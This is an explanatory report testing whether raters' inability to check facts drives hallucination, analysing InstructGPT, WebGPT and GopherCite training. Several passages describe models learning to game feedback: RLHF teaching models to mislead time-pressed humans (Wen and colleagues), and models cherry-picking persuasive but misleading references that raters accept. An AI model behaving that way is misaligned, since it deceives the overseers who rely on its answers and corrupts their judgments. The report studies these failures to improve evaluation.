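# Search-assisted and evidence-backed feedback as a test of whether raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination

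## The hypothesis and what would test it

Search-assisted and evidence-backed feedback is a family of methods for training the language models behind chatbots. Developers commonly improve a chatbot by having paid workers read its answers and say which they prefer, often with nothing to check the answers against. Evidence-backed methods give sources to whoever judges the answers. These may be web pages the model visited, passages it copied, or search results found by an automated fact-checker. OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Meta have all built such systems.

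Search-assisted and evidence-backed feedback both address hallucination, in which a model states a plausible falsehood as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether training on human feedback reduces or increases hallucination. One natural suspicion is that raters cannot tell a real dissertation title from an invented one, so training rewards whatever sounds right. If that is the main cause, letting raters check facts should prevent much of the hallucination.

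### How feedback training works

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same request. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much people would like the answer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure, to adjust the language model so that its answers would score highly. The reward model does the scoring at this last stage, so no human reads the answers. Some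 systems skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-n, which means they sample n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

In this report, an evaluator is any person or system that scores a model's answers during training, and a rater is a human evaluator, usually a paid contractor.

The reward model's only training signal is which answer raters preferred. Its training formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed rankings as likely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they also had raters tick a box for hallucination, but the formula does not include that label.

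Suppose a rater compares two replies to the dissertation question. One gives a title, a university and a year, while the other admits to not knowing. Without a library catalogue open, the rater chooses the specific reply because it looks like a good answer. The data doesn't record that the title was false. The reward model can learn that replies with these details tend to win, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward such replies, including for people whose dissertations never appeared in its training text. OpenAI (2022) described a milder case of the same effect when it released ChatGPT. Its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and the model became wordy.

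A rater who notices an error may still rank the answer first if the instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, they told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

The InstructGPT results hint that raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination. On tasks such as summarising, where the request contains everything the answer needs and a rater can check the answer against it, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. This is only a hint, because GPT-3 was trained with neither demonstrations nor rankings, and adding either could have produced the drop.

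### The hypothesis and its rivals

The rater-limited hypothesis holds that hallucination survives feedback training mainly because raters cannot tell false claims from true ones. It implies that enabling raters to catch these errors would substantially lower hallucination even if nothing else changed. This is a stronger claim than that raters miss errors, which hardly anyone would deny.

A version of this hypothesis appeared in ChatGPT's release notes, where OpenAI explained the model's plausible but wrong answers partly by the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning. The same sentence gave two other reasons: training for caution makes the model decline questions it can answer, and human demonstrators know different things from the model. Three rival explanations have enough support that a test needs to rule them out.

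A model may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. No evaluator can reward a fact that the model never produces. Demonstrations may then increase hallucination. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's John Schulman argues that imitating correct answers the model does not know teaches it to make answers up.

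The scoring rule may reward guessing even when evaluators catch every error. If a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. Most of the popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring.

The reward model may instead fail to learn from the factual errors that raters notice. Raters rank whole answers, so an error they spot is only one of many influences on the ranking. A reward model trained only on rankings may learn how length and tone affect them but not how factual errors do.

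The reward-model explanation is easy to confuse with the rater-limited one, because in both the training signal fails to penalise errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a time-pressed human approves of it, and the automatic score that training maximises. The rater-limited hypothesis is that human approval fails to track correctness, while the reward-model explanation is that the automatic score fails to track human approval.

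It is hard to tell from the usual accuracy figures how much is lost between raters' approval and the reward model's score. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of the raters it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That suggests little loss for preferences in general, but it could hide a larger loss on factual errors. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping the winner and loser in 10% of comparisons lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. If a similarly small share of comparisons depend on a factual error, a reward model could ignore them all and its overall accuracy might barely change. This is an analogy, since the swaps were random and factual errors are not. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy more directly by giving reward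 models four answers, only one of which was accurate. The leading models picked it between 67% and 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Reward models can therefore detect factual errors, but even the leading ones in 2025 missed at least one case in eight.

### When does guessing pay?

A small calculation helps to see how checking and scoring interact. It is illustrative only, and much simpler than any real training run.

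Take one claim that the model could make or leave out. The claim is true with probability p. If it is false, the evaluator notices with probability q, the catch rate. A claim that passes earns 1 and a claim that the evaluator catches costs c. Abstention, which means declining to answer or leaving the claim out, earns a. The evaluator catches the claim with probability (1 − p)q, so the expected reward for making it is

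1 − (1 − p)q − (1 − p)qc = 1 − (1 − p)q(1 + c).

Abstention pays better when a is larger than this, which happens when p is below the threshold

p* = 1 − (1 − a) / (q(1 + c)).

If abstention earns nothing and a caught falsehood loses one point (a = 0, c = 1), a catch rate of q = 0.4 gives a threshold of 1 − 1/0.8, or −0.25. No probability is below that, so the model scores best by always guessing. At a catch rate of 0.8 the threshold is 0.375, and the model should abstain when it assigns its answer a lower probability than that. With perfect checking the threshold is 0.5. Improving the evaluators makes abstention worthwhile only once q exceeds 0.5, and each improvement beyond that point raises the threshold.

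This is a simple version of the rater-limited hypothesis, and it depends on c. If a = 0 and c = 0, a caught falsehood earns zero, the same as abstaining. The threshold becomes 1 − 1/q, which is never above zero because the catch rate q cannot exceed 1. Abstaining therefore never scores better than guessing, and even an evaluator who knew every fact would still train the model to guess.

Penalties and checking can also substitute for each other, because the formula multiplies q by (1 + c). With a penalty of 9, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering for the most doubtful claims once the catch rate passes 0.1. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect, since a = 0.5 with no penalty gives the thresholds just worked out for a = 0 and c = 1. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only when more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for mistakes. This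 is the special case with q = 1 and a = 0, where the threshold is t. We therefore can't tell whether the raters are the constraint without knowing how the scoring treats errors that raters catch.

Better checking can lower hallucination even where abstaining can't score higher than answering, because models also choose among claims. Let c = 0 and compare a claim that is 90% likely to be true with a more striking one that is 50% likely. At a catch rate of 0.4, they score 0.96 and 0.80 on average, so a bonus of 0.2 for being striking is enough to make the less likely claim score higher. With perfect checking, they score 0.9 and 0.5, and the same bonus is too small to change which claim scores higher. This improvement requires that the model have the more likely claim available.

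The calculation assumes that evaluators accept every true claim. Real evaluators reject some, particularly when they require evidence and none is available. Suppose they wrongly reject one true claim in five, with the same penalty as for a caught falsehood. With q = 0.8, a = 0 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The model then makes fewer claims, so it hallucinates less but also withholds some true claims.

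It also assumes that the model can estimate its own p, since a model that can't distinguish its doubtful claims from the rest can't selectively drop them, whatever the incentive. This is a strong assumption for a model that invents dissertation titles, though *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

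The argument also assumes that p and q stay fixed during training. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. People accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before feedback training and 65.1% after the model was trained against a reward model built from human judgments of such answers. The answers became barely more correct. The catch rate therefore fell from about 0.59 to 0.35, which, with a = 0 and c = 1, lowers the threshold from roughly 0.15 to below zero. These people could see the passage throughout, so supplying evidence doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that describe images, where some false descriptions are hard to spot even with the picture in view.

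As for p, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this kind of payoff comparison using reinforcement learning on small models. One response earned a sure reward with no check, and the alternative earned more, but only if an automatic checker accepted it. In one of the seven set-ups, the sure reward was for saying "I don't know" and the alternative was to answer a grade-school mathematics problem. When the checked attempt had the higher expected reward at the start, no run ended with the model settling on the sure reward. Some runs that started slightly below that threshold also avoided this outcome, because training under the checker raised the model's success rate. Control runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and every one that started below the threshold ended with the model settling on the sure reward. The threshold seems a fair guide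 to the initial incentive, and a checker that rewards real success can move the model across it.

### Documents for the model, evidence for the evaluator

Evaluators who are given evidence to check against judge whether it supports a claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. Support and truth usually go together, but a bad source can support a false claim, and a true claim may have no source available. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether the quoted evidence was enough to convince them of the whole answer, and warned that some supported claims are false. In the calculation above, evidence can therefore raise the catch rate for invented claims while leaving it low, or even lowering it, for false claims that come with a respectable-looking quotation.

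A worse problem for testing the hypothesis is that the early systems gave evidence to both the raters and the model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had their model collect references while browsing so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research. But the model also wrote its answers from those references, so it went from closed-book (answering from what it learned in training) to open-book (answering with documents in view). Sparrow, the DeepMind dialogue system described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), likewise showed its search results to both the model and the raters. If such a system hallucinates less than its predecessor, the reason may be that raters could check its answers better, or simply that the model could look up the answers.

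Separating the two explanations takes four training conditions: evidence given to neither the evaluator nor the model, to the evaluator only, to the model only, and to both. The table lists the results expected in each condition if a given explanation were the main one.

| Who has the evidence | Evaluators cannot check | Model lacks knowledge | Score rewards guessing | Reward model loses the signal |
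|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hallucination persists | Hallucination persists | Hallucination persists | Hallucination persists |
| Evaluator only | Large fall | Fall only as far as the model says less | Little fall until the score changes | Little fall, unless checks feed the reward directly |
| Model only | Small fall; the model still embellishes | Large fall | Fall where the documents hold the answer; guessing elsewhere | Some fall, from the documents alone |
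| Both | About the same as evaluator only | About the same as model only | About the same as model only | About the same as model only, unless the reward model uses the evidence too |

Giving evidence to both the model and the evaluator, as the early systems did, is the weakest way to distinguish the explanations, because hallucination should fall under almost any of them. Giving it only to the evaluator is a much better test. The model gets no new facts, so a large fall in hallucination would have to come from using facts it already had or from making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a closed-book model this way, with a reward that checks each claim against web search results, and report that hallucination fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality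 Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran the method with a tenth of the training and found that precision barely changed.

It is rarer for only the model to have access to documents. Glaese and colleagues mention SeeKeR, a dialogue system that retrieved documents to write from but did not show them to raters during evaluation. SeeKeR did not use reinforcement learning, so it shows how documents affect a model's answers but not what feedback would have added. Each kind of access might also achieve little alone but a lot when combined, for instance if the model needs documents to have anything true to say and raters need them to notice when it strays from the evidence. In that case, neither the model's lack of access nor the raters' would be the single limiting factor.

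Testing the scoring-rule explanation requires a further comparison, because changing access to evidence doesn't change the scoring rule. One would hold checking fixed, ideally at perfect accuracy, and vary the penalty for errors or the credit for abstention. This comparison is still needed when documents are available, since Kalai and colleagues point out that a score with no penalty for errors rewards guessing whenever a search doesn't return a clear answer. To test the reward-model explanation, one would compare training a reward model on rankings from raters who have evidence with using the same raters' verdicts directly as the reward. This comparison also depends on whether the reward model receives the evidence, as WebGPT's did when it received the references along with the answer.

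Any of these comparisons can mislead if it counts only false claims. A model that gives one safe, correct fact about a person has the same perfect factual precision (the share of its checkable claims that are correct) as a model that gives fifty correct facts. Factual recall, meaning how many of the relevant correct facts the answer contains, distinguishes them. If false claims fall and recall holds steady, the model already had knowledge that poor checking had failed to draw out. If recall also falls, the model has mostly learned to say less. That may well be an improvement, and evaluators may still have been the constraint, but it doesn't supply the knowledge the model lacked.

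Evaluator-only experiments are also confounded, because they tend to replace the raters with software. The raters gave one overall judgment, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) notes that annotators making such judgments may ignore factual errors. The software counts correct claims, is unaffected by fatigue, and its count goes directly into training. If hallucination then falls, the narrower question or the missing reward model may explain more of the drop than the search results do. The cleanest design would keep the raters, their instructions, the reward model and a closed-book language model unchanged, and give the search results to half of the raters.

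## WebGPT: answers with references for raters to check

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search the web, copy passages from the pages it opened and write a cited answer from them. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters find it very hard to judge a bare claim, which may be technical, subjective or vague, and much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports it. Jacob Hilton, a member of the team, later said in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* that one motive for the project was the hypothesis that models hallucinate because raters can't check facts.

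### Browsing and quoting

The model receives web pages as text. At each step it gets a summary containing the question, the quotes it has collected, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. It replies with one command, which can search Microsoft Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Each step starts afresh, so the summary is the model's only record of earlier pages. In one example from Nakano and colleagues, the question is how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The summary lists the past actions as a search, a click on a blog about birds, a quotation and a step back to the search results, with 96 actions left.

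The model collects references with the quote command. The software searches the current page for the text the model quotes, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the text is there, the software saves it as a reference along with the page's title and domain. A made-up quotation won't match the page, so it never becomes a reference.

After browsing ends, the model receives the question and the quotes it collected as references, but not the full pages, and writes its answer. Any unsupported detail must therefore come from what GPT-3 learned in its original training or from a bad paraphrase of the quotes. Raters saw the same quotes, so they were well placed to notice either.

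The team also tried to stop the model from copying ready-made answers by removing links to Reddit and Quora and blocking any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64

Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. One question was why we decided that certain words were "bad". Such questions need an answer of a paragraph or more, so a model has many chances to invent details.

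Contractors first answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, which recorded their actions. They produced about 6,000 demonstrations, each taking around 15 minutes. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the contractors' commands and answers, a method called behaviour cloning.

Next, contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The reward model's input also included the references.

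The strongest version of WebGPT uses best-of-64 with the largest behaviour-cloned model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Raters preferred its answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the reward model instead, the preference rate was only 58%. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 added little benefit, so the team left it out of the main evaluations.

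Best-of-64 leaves the behaviour-cloned model unchanged and uses raters' feedback, through the reward model, only to choose among 64 of its answers. This can remove an invented detail only if at least one of those answers lacks it and the reward model ranks such an answer first.

### How raters compared two answers

OpenAI gave its raters a video, a detailed instruction document and a paid trial. Most had a university degree. The full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps:

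1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or if nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well the references support each claim, and how relevant the claim is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and on coherence.
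7. Give an overall verdict on usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

A comparison took about ten minutes on average. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective.

For their overall verdict, WebGPT's raters were instructed to give first priority to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it addressed the question. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when producing training data. WebGPT's raters therefore had both references to check claims against and an instruction to prioritize what they found. Either could have improved the feedback, and raters can be given such an instruction without references.

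Much of this checking was not used to train the model. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of comparisons. In the rest, they only had to give an overall verdict. The reward model learned only from that verdict, which the team reduced to better, worse or equal. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the more detailed judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

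The effect of training on such verdicts may have little to do with factual support. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reward models trained on the WebGPT comparisons gave scores that correlated strongly with answer length. Reinforcement learning raised the scores only a little among answers of similar length, so most of the increase came from longer answers. The experiment started from a different language model, and OpenAI's own reward model may not have had the same bias. But the result is consistent with a reward model failing to learn which answers are factually supported, even when the raters had evidence to check.

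### Did references make raters agree?

If references make answers easier to judge, two raters comparing the same pair of answers should agree more often. Nakano and colleagues write that references improve agreement. Their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

OpenAI got similar figures in two other projects from the same period, neither of which supplied references. One was InstructGPT, and the other, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used raters' comparisons to train a model that summarises Reddit posts.

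| Project | What raters judged | What they had to check it against | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Short summaries of Reddit posts | The original post | 72% in the training data, 73% in the main evaluation |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers to open-ended questions | Quoted references | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to a wide mix of requests | The request itself | 72.6%, or 77.3% for a separate group who produced no training data |

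WebGPT's agreement rate is no higher than the others, but references may still have helped. Raters in the summarisation project also had evidence of a kind, because they could easily check a summary of a few dozen words against the post beside it. Long explanations are probably harder to compare, so without references WebGPT's raters might have agreed less than 73% of the time.

The two teams also counted ties differently. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other stated a preference, while Stiennon and colleagues left ties out. If this happened in a fifth of WebGPT's comparisons, and the raters never both called a tie, they would have agreed on about 79% of the remaining comparisons.

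Agreement is also an imprecise measure of whether raters can check facts, since raters may differ over what makes a good answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that even their researchers agreed only 73% of the time on one set of summaries, and attributed much of the noise to the comparisons being difficult and subjective. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed a comparison first. Raters can also agree and be wrong, since two people who read the same misleading quotation may both accept a false claim.

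### What improved

Raters using the detailed procedure preferred WebGPT's best answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI says in its announcement that the two sets of answers were about equally accurate, so the model's advantage seems to have come mostly from qualities other than accuracy.

The preference rates give a rough estimate of how well the model did before the reward model began choosing its answers. By the formula that relates reward scores to preferences, the 68% preference over the behaviour-cloned model is a lead of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 points, and the 56% preference over the demonstrators is a lead of about 0.24. If all the answers sit on a single scale, the behaviour-cloned model was about 0.51 points behind the demonstrators, and raters would have preferred its answers only about 37% of the time. Choosing among 64 answers would then have taken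 the system from clearly below the demonstrators to slightly above them. That gain of about 0.75 points is large compared with the gain of about 0.13 from doubling the number of demonstrations.

This is the most favourable result in the project for the rater-limited hypothesis. If the behaviour-cloned model was also less accurate than the demonstrators, the raters' feedback must have helped close that gap. But the 68% is an overall preference, which also reflects clarity and completeness, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

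Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. For this test the team removed the citations, hired new raters, and gave them short instructions that included using a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. Nakano and colleagues consider this comparison less meaningful than the one with demonstrators. Checking an answer without references often takes expertise even with a search engine, and many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort replies. Beating those replies is also weak evidence on whether WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3.

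The comparison with GPT-3 uses TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3, given a plain question-and-answer prompt, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people.

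WebGPT almost always tried to answer, so its improvement did not come from abstaining more. By contrast, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when prompted to be careful. WebGPT's browser had commands for giving up on a nonsensical or controversial question, but none for giving up because there was too little evidence.

This improvement also doesn't show that references were necessary. Ouyang and colleagues report that one version of InstructGPT, which had no browser and whose raters had no references, gave true answers 75.5% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 75.2% of the time. The comparison is loose, because software scored those answers while people scored WebGPT's, and Ouyang and colleagues found only small gains on TruthfulQA when people did the scoring. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that better-informed raters caused WebGPT's result.

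TruthfulQA also focuses on imitative falsehoods, which a model's training objective rewards. A model that learns to predict human writing will repeat a popular myth because people often write it, even with more data or computing power. *TruthfulQA* (2021) describes these errors as unlikely to go away as models grow. Nakano and colleagues distinguish them from non-imitative falsehoods, which occur when a model fails to achieve its training objective, and place most hallucinations in this second group. An invented dissertation title is one example, since a better predictor would have got the title right. A good TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model invents details.

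Even for imitative falsehoods, checking by raters is only part of Nakano and colleagues' explanation. They believe WebGPT repeats fewer myths because it has an incentive to use reliable sources, which they attribute to Bing's filtering and their own instructions. Bing's filtering affects which documents the model can read. The instructions asked for trustworthy references in both demonstrations and comparisons, so the model could have learned to use them by imitation before any rater compared two answers.

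### Documents or better checking?

TriviaQA, a dataset of short questions from trivia websites, gives the clearest measurement of what documents contribute. The behaviour-cloned model browsed and wrote an answer, and a separate copy of GPT-3, trained on 256 questions, turned it into the short reply that the dataset expects. For comparison, Nakano and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-3 on the same questions without WebGPT's output.

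Accuracy rose from 58.7% without WebGPT to 69.5% with it, which eliminated about a quarter of the errors. On questions that didn't overlap with TriviaQA's training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. This was the largest gain on any subset tested, as one would expect if the documents supplied facts that the model lacked.

The model behind these gains learned to browse from demonstrations alone and was used without best-of-64 sampling. Raters' preferences influenced it only indirectly, for instance because the team used reward-model scores to decide when to stop training. The result is therefore good evidence that access to documents reduces errors, but almost no evidence about the effect of better checking. It also doesn't show how much documents would help with long answers, where a model can find the right fact and still add wrong ones.

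Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3 in long answers, but they did not test this directly because their raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. They rely instead on earlier research showing that retrieval reduces hallucination, and on the finding that WebGPT is about as accurate as the demonstrators. The earlier research is evidence that access to documents helps, and the demonstrators had that access too, so neither finding shows whether giving raters references to check also reduces hallucination.

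Although WebGPT was designed to make checking easier, raters apparently still caught too few subtle errors for hallucination to be measured with confidence. Nakano and colleagues report that the remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and seldom wild inventions. A careful reader should be able to find such mistakes by comparing the answer with its quotes. They may have survived because raters missed them, because the reward model gave them too little weight, or because all 64 answers contained some mistake. The published results don't distinguish these possibilities.

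OpenAI never trained a version of WebGPT with the references hidden from raters, so the effect of showing them is unknown. Best-of-64 would have made this fairly simple to test because it leaves the language model unchanged. A second group of raters could have compared the same pairs of answers without seeing the references, and OpenAI could have trained a second reward model on their judgments. Each reward model would then choose from the same 64 answers, and independent fact-checkers would count the false claims in the chosen answers. Any difference would come from what the raters could see. Without this test, only the improvement from giving the model documents has a clear cause.

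### Convincing references for false answers

Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Suppose one answer contradicts a popular belief and cites a dull encyclopaedia entry, while another agrees with the belief and quotes a confidently written article. The references the rater sees support both answers. The rater would need to notice that the article is unreliable, but raters could usually skip the step of rating how trustworthy the sources were.

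In one of its failures on TruthfulQA, WebGPT was asked whether a wish made while dreaming will succeed. It quoted an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. GopherCite, a quoting system built by Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, also gave answers to TruthfulQA questions that were supported but false.

Nakano and colleagues see early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. They asked it about ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, wording each question in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. For the moon landing, for example, the affirming question was why the government faked it. Affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, but with only 60 questions, the team calls the evidence suggestive. The pattern could also have a simpler cause, since a search that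 repeats a false assumption is more likely to return pages that share it.

Selecting from many answers increases the risk of cherry-picking. If 2% of a model's answers pair a false claim with a persuasive quotation, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 does so is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Such an answer is selected only if the reward model scores it highest. This may happen if the reward model was trained on the verdicts of raters who were persuaded by such quotations, and selection would then favour the errors that raters are worst at catching.

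Users face the same problem. Nakano and colleagues worry that citations make WebGPT's answers look authoritative and so encourage people to rely on them too much. Only later studies examined how often people check citations.

As a remedy, Nakano and colleagues propose debate, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. A rater who would otherwise see only the confident article would also see the best source against the claim. This could help raters catch more false claims that have some support, the kind that a single set of references handles worst. It would work only if contrary evidence exists, the opposing model finds it and the rater can tell which source to trust. Nakano and colleagues did not test debate, and it would give raters more to read in a task that already took them ten minutes.

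## GopherCite: verbatim quotes and the gap between supported and true

GopherCite is a question-answering system that DeepMind built in 2022 from Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. It gives a short answer and backs it with a passage copied word for word from a web page. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), compares the two models' answers when asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but it hallucinated the 1936 date. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

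GopherCite's software sends the question to Google Search unchanged and gives the model long extracts from the resulting pages, whereas WebGPT learns to browse. Every trained version of GopherCite had these search results, so comparing the versions shows what raters' feedback added beyond access to documents. Menick and colleagues also had people judge one set of answers twice, once for whether the evidence supported them and once for whether they were true.

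### Answer first, quote second

The model writes one string of text in which special markers set off the answer, the title of a page and the quotation. Language models write from left to right, so the probability of the whole string is a product of two terms:

P(answer, quote | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quote | answer, question, pages).

The model therefore writes its answer first and then picks a supporting passage. It has the pages as input while answering, so the answer may well have come from that passage, but the training doesn't require this. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) suggested to Irving, one of the system's designers, that the training objective amounts to making up convincing evidence. Irving replied that the model does read the document before it answers, and that the team never thought one quote was enough and planned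 to add more later, including some from an opponent.

The quotations are verbatim because of constrained sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one. GopherCite can use any token while writing its answer, but after the marker that opens a quotation, the software rules out every token that would not match text in the retrieved pages. It does the same for the page title. Because the software was a prototype, reinforcement learning also penalized quotations that didn't match their source.

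Raters therefore didn't have to worry about invented quotations. They only had to judge whether a real passage backed up the answer.

### Two questions for the raters

Raters saw a question and two answers, each next to its quotation and page title. For each answer they decided whether to tick two boxes, and then they chose the answer they preferred.

The first box was for a plausible answer, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply. The second was for a supported answer, meaning that the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer can meet either standard without meeting the other. When asked what date the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave an exact date but quoted lyrics that contain no date, so its answer was plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that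 does, and quoted a web page that made the same claim. Raters marked that answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why.

Neither box directly records whether the answer is true. The instructions told raters to withhold the "supported" mark if they already knew an answer was false. But they also told raters not to search, and the interface hid the page's address. The published instructions describe every quotation as coming from Wikipedia and ask raters to assume Wikipedia is always correct, although the system also quoted other sites.

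If only one answer received both ticks, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they could judge by helpfulness, brevity and natural English. Like OpenAI's instructions for WebGPT, these rules put support ahead of style.

DeepMind also selected its raters. In the first round, 100 crowdworkers with university degrees judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers. After three more rounds the pool had 113 people, who supplied all the human ratings used for training. With only 20 items, luck must have decided some cases, and some disagreements over preference were probably matters of taste. Still, about three-quarters of these graduates failed even though they could see the evidence, which suggests that raters need more than a quotation to check answers well.

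### What the reward model learned from

OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations for WebGPT. DeepMind instead prompted Gopher with a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked raters which were good. The team then made the supervised version of GopherCite by briefly training Gopher on about 5,000 answers, all of which raters had marked both plausible and supported.

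The team trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. Raters compared 27,425 of them, and the team built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims that people have marked as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Some of the FEVER pairs set a claim against its negation, with the same quotation for both. Others gave the same answer twice, once with the real evidence and once with random sentences, so that only the evidence made one better.

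The reward model receives the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers from the same material as a human rater. As a result, neither the rater nor the reward model can detect when the sentence after the quotation contradicts it.

The reward model was trained to predict two things, weighted equally: which answer the rater preferred, as in WebGPT, and whether the rater had marked an answer as both plausible and supported. It therefore learned directly from raters' judgments of support, which a ranking alone might have obscured. This makes it less likely that the reward model lost the raters' factual judgments, which is one of the rival explanations for hallucination. DeepMind didn't report a version without the second target, so it's unclear how much that target helped.

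### What feedback added to search

The team compared versions by pass rate, which here means the share of answers that most of their raters marked both plausible and supported. The questions came from ELI5 and Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, which picks its own quote | not tested | 20.7% |
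| Prompted Gopher, with software picking the quote | not tested | 42.1% |
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| Reference answers with reference evidence | 83.5% | none available |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate of the first answer by about ten points on both datasets. Choosing the best of 64 supervised answers raised it by 29.6 points on Natural Questions and 21.5 on ELI5. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and the 90% confidence intervals for the ten-point gains overlap, but the best-of-64 gains are too large to be noise. The raters who judged the ELI5 answers had no part in the training, so those gains don't depend on the habits of the 113 people in the pool.

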